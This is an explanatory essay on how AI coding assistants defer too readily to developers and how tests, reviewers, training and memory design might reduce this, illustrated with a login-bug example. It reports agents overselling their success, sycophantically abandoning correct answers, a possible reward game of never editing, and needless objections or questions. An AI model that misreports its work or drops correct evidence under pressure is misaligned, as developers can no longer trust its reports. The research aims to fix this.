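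Tests are most useful when their expected results don't come from the agent that wrote the code. Before the agent starts on the login fix, someone who knows the system could write a test in which Ana's stored address keeps its capital letter. The obvious fix would fail this test. Writing the test requires knowing about the stored addresses, so part of the work is finding someone who knows about them before that knowledge is lost.

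A second model can't be relied on to catch a bug when neither the code nor its description indicates the intended behaviour. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gave AI reviewers short Python functions, each with one planted bug. At first, the functions' descriptions revealed the intended behaviour, so the experiment mostly confirmed that a written specification helps. With neutral descriptions, the reviewers' success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the code contained a hint of the rule it broke. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models all showed this pattern. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little by themselves, but the explanation is convincing. If nothing in the code indicates that stored addresses contain capitals, a model from a different company lacks that information too.

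Static analysis, the method security scanners use, is independent in another way. It applies fixed rules, so neither the developer's opinion nor the agent's fluent explanation affects the result. A suitable scanner might catch the parcel search that let strangers read every order. It would not catch the login problem, which doesn't match a known pattern. Scanners also missed many flaws in the security experiments.

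AI reviewers can comment on a much wider range of problems, and developers do respond to them. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 review comments by three agents in 341 Python projects on GitHub. They counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked the discussion as resolved:

| Agent | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
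| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

Copilot's higher rate doesn't mean it finds more important problems. Only 18% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. A fifth of Copilot's were about documentation, which is usually easy to fix and hard to object to.

Only about 7% of the unresolved comments received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 of these discussions and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114. In the rest, the most common reason for leaving a comment unresolved was that the code was intentional (112 discussions), followed by the agent being wrong (67). Both reasons suggest that the agents often lacked knowledge of the project. For the roughly 93% of unresolved comments without a reply, the record doesn't show whether developers considered or ignored them.

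Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included ready-made code, compared with 64.6% of those that didn't. GitHub lets developers apply such code directly, so the higher rate could mean that the suggestions were better or just that they were easier to accept. The acceptance rate for code suggestions is ambiguous in the same way.

Helping developers find serious errors is harder than helping them find minor ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but not more serious ones, and didn't save time. The paper also describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close.

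An AI reviewer's benefit can disappear if developers review less carefully because of it. Suppose a developer finds 70% of defects alone, and an AI reviewer catches half of those the developer misses. Together they find 85%. If the developer then reads less carefully and finds only 40%, together they find 70%, the same as the developer originally found alone. If both tend to miss the same defects, they find less than 70%.

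In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed reported concern that overreliance on AI leads to shallower review. They had helpful strategies for the other main problems, such as imprecise or badly presented comments. One developer had the AI's comments appear one at a time, to avoid reading 15 at once. But they had no strategies for overreliance.

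A team could try hiding the AI's comments until the human reviewer has submitted their own. This borrows the "choose first" design from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment and prevents the reviewer from treating a lack of AI comments as a sign that the code is fine. It also gives up most of the time AI review might save, so it makes most sense for changes like the database rewrite, where a missed error would be far worse than the time spent on a second careful reading.

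## Model behaviours that reduce undue deference

Better tools and workflows can catch an error after an assistant has gone along with it. An assistant that deferred less could prevent some of these errors, and its objections would give the developer a reason to look more closely.

Five behaviours might reduce undue deference, and one flawed request can illustrate them all. The developer blames `check_password` for the failed logins and asks the agent to rewrite it, but the fault is in the address lookup.

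### Objecting with evidence

> `check_password` isn't the cause. When I log in as ana@example.com, `find_account` finds nothing, because the stored address is Ana@example.com. Shall I fix the lookup instead?

The developer can test this objection in a minute, which they couldn't do with a vague "Are you sure?"

The easiest way to get more objections from a model is to ask for them. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to invite agreement, such as false statements from a supposed expert. The main judge, which scored the replies for sycophancy from 1 to 5, was one of the eight. The average score fell from 2.21 without special instructions to 1.16 with a short instruction to challenge false premises. A longer procedure, which made the model check the facts and choose a stance before replying, lowered the average only to 1.42.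 The study didn't test coding agents, and because all the prompts were designed to provoke sycophancy, it can't show how often the instruction makes a model object to someone who is right.

Companies can also train models to object. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes two earlier methods. Wei and colleagues trained models on generated questions whose correct answers did not depend on the user's opinion. Papadatos and Freedman detected signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and used them to select less sycophantic replies.

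Reducing deference is difficult because a model should sometimes change its mind, for example when the developer pastes in a log showing that `check_password` crashed. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models. After a model answered a question, the researchers gave it either a user's unsupported disagreement or a reference note with real evidence. They counted how often disagreement made the model abandon a correct answer and how often evidence made it correct a wrong one.

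They then trained the models either to resist disagreement or to do that and also follow evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates changed by these percentage points:

| Questions | Training | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Resist disagreement | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Fact-checking | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Obscure facts | Resist disagreement | −41.9 | +9.6 |
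| Obscure facts | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Numerical reasoning | Resist disagreement | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training a model only to resist disagreement can make it stubborn, although this didn't happen with obscure facts. Training it to accept correction as well helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the combined training didn't improve both abilities. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours depend on overlapping parts of the models, which may be why they are hard to separate.

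*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) had more success by splitting the training reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and another for staying faithful to the evidence provided. Sycophancy fell in all five models trained this way. It fell by up to 17 points on a test where the prompt hints at an answer, a form of pressure absent from the training. Neither study tested coding agents, so we don't know whether an agent trained this way would both reject the developer's diagnosis and accept the log.

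Training against sycophancy may also need to start earlier. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every major stage of training and found that sycophancy was usually well established before training on human preferences began. This finding is compatible with the evidence that preference training amplifies sycophancy, because that training multiplies the model's existing odds of agreement.

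Developers may come to ignore frequent objections, as they ignore permission prompts. Suppose a developer makes 100 requests, ten of them flawed. An assistant that objects to eight of the flawed requests and 18 of the sound ones raises 26 objections, of which only eight are right. After a few weeks, the developer may dismiss them all unread, including the one about `check_password`. If the assistant objected to the same eight flawed requests but only two sound ones, eight of its ten objections would be right. Tests of deference should therefore include users who are right and count the needless objections those users receive.

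### Asking a clarifying question

> Can you give me one affected customer's address, as they entered it at signup and as they typed it when the login failed?

The developer can answer this question from a support ticket, and the answer would point to the lookup. The agent can ask it without knowing that the diagnosis is wrong.

An instruction can prompt a coding agent to ask clarifying questions. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests how well coding agents clarify requests, tells them to ask when a request is ambiguous or lacks critical details. It creates ambiguous requests from clear programming problems by removing goals or constraints, or by replacing precise terms with vague ones.

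Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to ask better questions. It earned rewards for questions that were not already answered in the report, were specific to the problem, could be answered by the user and sought the most useful kinds of information. The researchers removed details from 250 real software issues, let different models ask about them, and gave the answers to a separate coding agent:

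| Who asked the questions | Questions per issue | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Trained small model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model matched GPT-5 while asking about 40% fewer questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent resolved only 24.4% of issues, hardly more than when it asked none. The trained model still struggled to notice missing information when doing so required a deep understanding of the code. The capital letters in Ana's stored address are probably missing information of this kind.

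Questions matter more when a request leaves out a lot. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Agents could question a simulated client only before they started work. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions and 75% when given the full requirements. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking questions.

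Li and colleagues also tested each agent's software and separately quizzed the agent on what the client wanted. Agents still answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The results show the value of asking, but not whether agents would ask without being told to, since their instructions included clarifying important details.

The main drawback of asking the developer questions is the time they take to answer. A question that takes five minutes to answer is worth asking if it has more than a 1 in 60 chance of preventing a five-hour repair. But ten such questions a day would take up most of an hour, and a hurried developer might start answering without thinking.

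### How often agents ask

Estimates of how often agents ask questions vary widely, even for the same agent. In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it had written. It asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the request was to write or change code, compared with 2.7% when the request was to explain or test it.

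Anthropic's study of half a million Claude Code sessions found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

Part of the gap arises because the 16.4% covers only the most complex tasks, while SWE-chat's 3% covers all tasks. The two studies also seem to count different things. SWE-chat's measure appears to be based on a Claude Code tool that presents a question with a set of options, so it would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply.

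Anthropic had a model classify why the agent stopped, and the reasons were broad:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If these shares also applied to the 16.4% of turns, the agent would have stopped to clarify a vague request in only about 2% of turns on the most complex tasks. The narrower definition could therefore explain much of the difference.

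SWE-chat covers open-source developers who published their sessions between January and September 2026, while Anthropic's study covers a much wider group of users in late 2025 and early 2026. The typical turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat, compared with 45 in Anthropic's study, which suggests that the work was different too.

Neither rate shows whether the agent asks often enough. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A question from the agent might have prevented some of these interruptions.

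### Stopping when no change is warranted

> I haven't changed `check_password`. It passes its tests and never handles the customer's address, so rewriting it wouldn't fix the login. If you want it rewritten for another reason, what should improve?

This reply saves the developer from reviewing a pointless edit. In the refactoring study by Jiang and colleagues, agents left the code alone in some turns, and in 47% of those turns they similarly explained that the code was already good.

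A developer can make an agent more willing to leave code unchanged by telling it that this is an acceptable result. A company could add training tasks in which the correct answer is to change nothing. It would have to mix them with tasks that do need a change, or the agent could earn the reward by never editing. Cursor's agent learned to do something similar when its reward didn't penalise it for leaving code unwritten.

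A good test would therefore measure both how often the agent edits code that needs no change and how often it leaves a real fault unfixed. Stopping too readily leaves the user's problem unsolved. If the agent replied only that `check_password` was fine, Ana would still be unable to log in, so it should also point to the lookup or ask for more information.

### Stating what was not verified

> I rewrote `check_password` as you asked, and its tests pass. I haven't confirmed that it caused the failed logins, because I couldn't reproduce one with a real customer's address.

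Here the agent has deferred, but the developer at least knows what to check. Without the second sentence, the developer could conclude from the passing tests that the problem was solved.

Whether a model learns to admit what it doesn't know depends partly on how its training scores wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help the model's score. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a better than even chance of being right. Training could likewise penalise a coding agent more for falsely reporting success than for admitting that it had not run a test.

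Current models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%.

These figures come from a test of factual knowledge, not code. A model that admits it doesn't know an obscure fact might still describe an untested repair as finished. The rate also doesn't reflect how many questions a model gets right, so a model that declined to answer anything would have a rate of zero.

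For coding, researchers can compare an agent's summary with the log of what it did. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, a developer who ran 50 such sessions a month would see roughly one case a month.

Admissions of uncertainty are useful only if they are specific. A developer will soon stop reading summaries that always end with a warning that the code may contain errors. The sample reply gives the developer a specific task, trying the login with a real customer's address.

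### Explaining so that the developer learns

> `log_in` finds the account first, then passes it to `check_password`. Try calling `find_account` with Ana's address in lower case. What does it return?

This reply leaves the last step to the developer, who will probably find the fault and may remember how the login function works. Claude Code's Learning mode, available since 2025, takes a similar approach. It explains its choices and leaves some short pieces of code for the developer to write.

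No published trial appears to have tested whether such a mode keeps professional developers better at finding errors. The nearest evidence is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who asked for explanations tended to score higher on the quiz, but students showed no significant improvement with Kazemitabaar and colleagues' more demanding interfaces.

A proper trial would randomly assign developers to a learning mode or an ordinary mode for several months, then ask them to find planted errors without AI. Ratings of how helpful the explanations seemed would be a poor substitute.

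Learning also takes time, and a developer dealing with an outage needs the login fixed immediately. The mode makes most sense for code that the developer will have to check again. A developer could switch it on for the login function and leave it off for a throwaway script.

### Separating preferences from facts in memory

An assistant that objects in one conversation may still defer in a later one if its memory keeps the developer's claim but drops the objection. Bensal and colleagues found that this can happen even with a model that resists pressure well within a conversation. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's mistaken view 1.6% of the time when it had the full earlier conversation, and 40.2% when it had notes from the memory system Mem0.

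Summarising both sides of the conversation reduced sycophancy, as did extracting notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The modified system recalled facts at least as well as existing systems.

Another approach is to treat preferences and factual claims differently. The developer's wish for Portuguese variable names is a preference, and the agent should follow it until the developer changes it. The statement that the database holds only lower-case addresses is a factual claim that may be false. A useful note would record who made the claim, when, and whether anyone had checked it:

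> 3 March: The developer said all stored addresses are lower case. The assistant found some with capitals. Check before relying on this.

Xiang and colleagues make this distinction in MemSyco-Bench. Four tests check whether a model can keep a remembered opinion out of a factual answer, apply a preference only where it belongs, put current evidence ahead of memory, and notice when a preference has changed. A fifth checks whether the model still uses valid preferences, so a model can't score well by ignoring its memory. Nobody appears to have tested such notes in long coding projects. They would take up more of the model's context window, and an agent that rechecked every remembered fact would be slow.

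### Who should yield

When a developer and an assistant disagree, the developer should make the final decision, and the assistant should supply the evidence needed to make it well. The developer answers for the code and usually knows more about its purpose. But the developer's authority doesn't settle questions of fact. For example, if a developer says that all stored email addresses are lower case, and one of them is Ana@example.com, the developer is wrong.

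A developer who repeats the request to rewrite `check_password` has given no new evidence about the cause of the bug, so the assistant shouldn't start agreeing with the developer's diagnosis. The repetition does make clear what the developer has decided, so the assistant can reasonably do the rewrite. It can then note in the pull request that the evidence still points to the lookup, so that the reviewer knows too.

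There are reasons for an assistant to be more insistent than this. Developers who trust it completely most need its objections, but they may skim the first one. A mistake can also harm someone outside the conversation who had no say in the decision, such as Ana. Agents currently drop their objections easily, as they did in the refactoring study.

One reason for an assistant to be less insistent is that it may be wrong. Developers often reject an AI reviewer's comment because the code is intentional, which the reviewer could not have determined. An insistent assistant can also be slow to accept correction. In Ma and colleagues' study, all four models were less likely to correct a wrong answer when the evidence was presented as the user's opinion than as a reference note. For Gemma 3 4B, the correction rate fell from 60% to 45%. An assistant could similarly resist a developer who explains why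 it is wrong.

How strongly an assistant should insist depends on the stakes. One clear objection is enough for a rewrite of `check_password`, which the developer can undo. The assistant should raise the matter again only if it finds new evidence, such as a test that still fails after the rewrite. Before running a command that rewrites every address in the live database, it should say what could go wrong and wait for explicit confirmation, even if the developer has already dismissed the concern.
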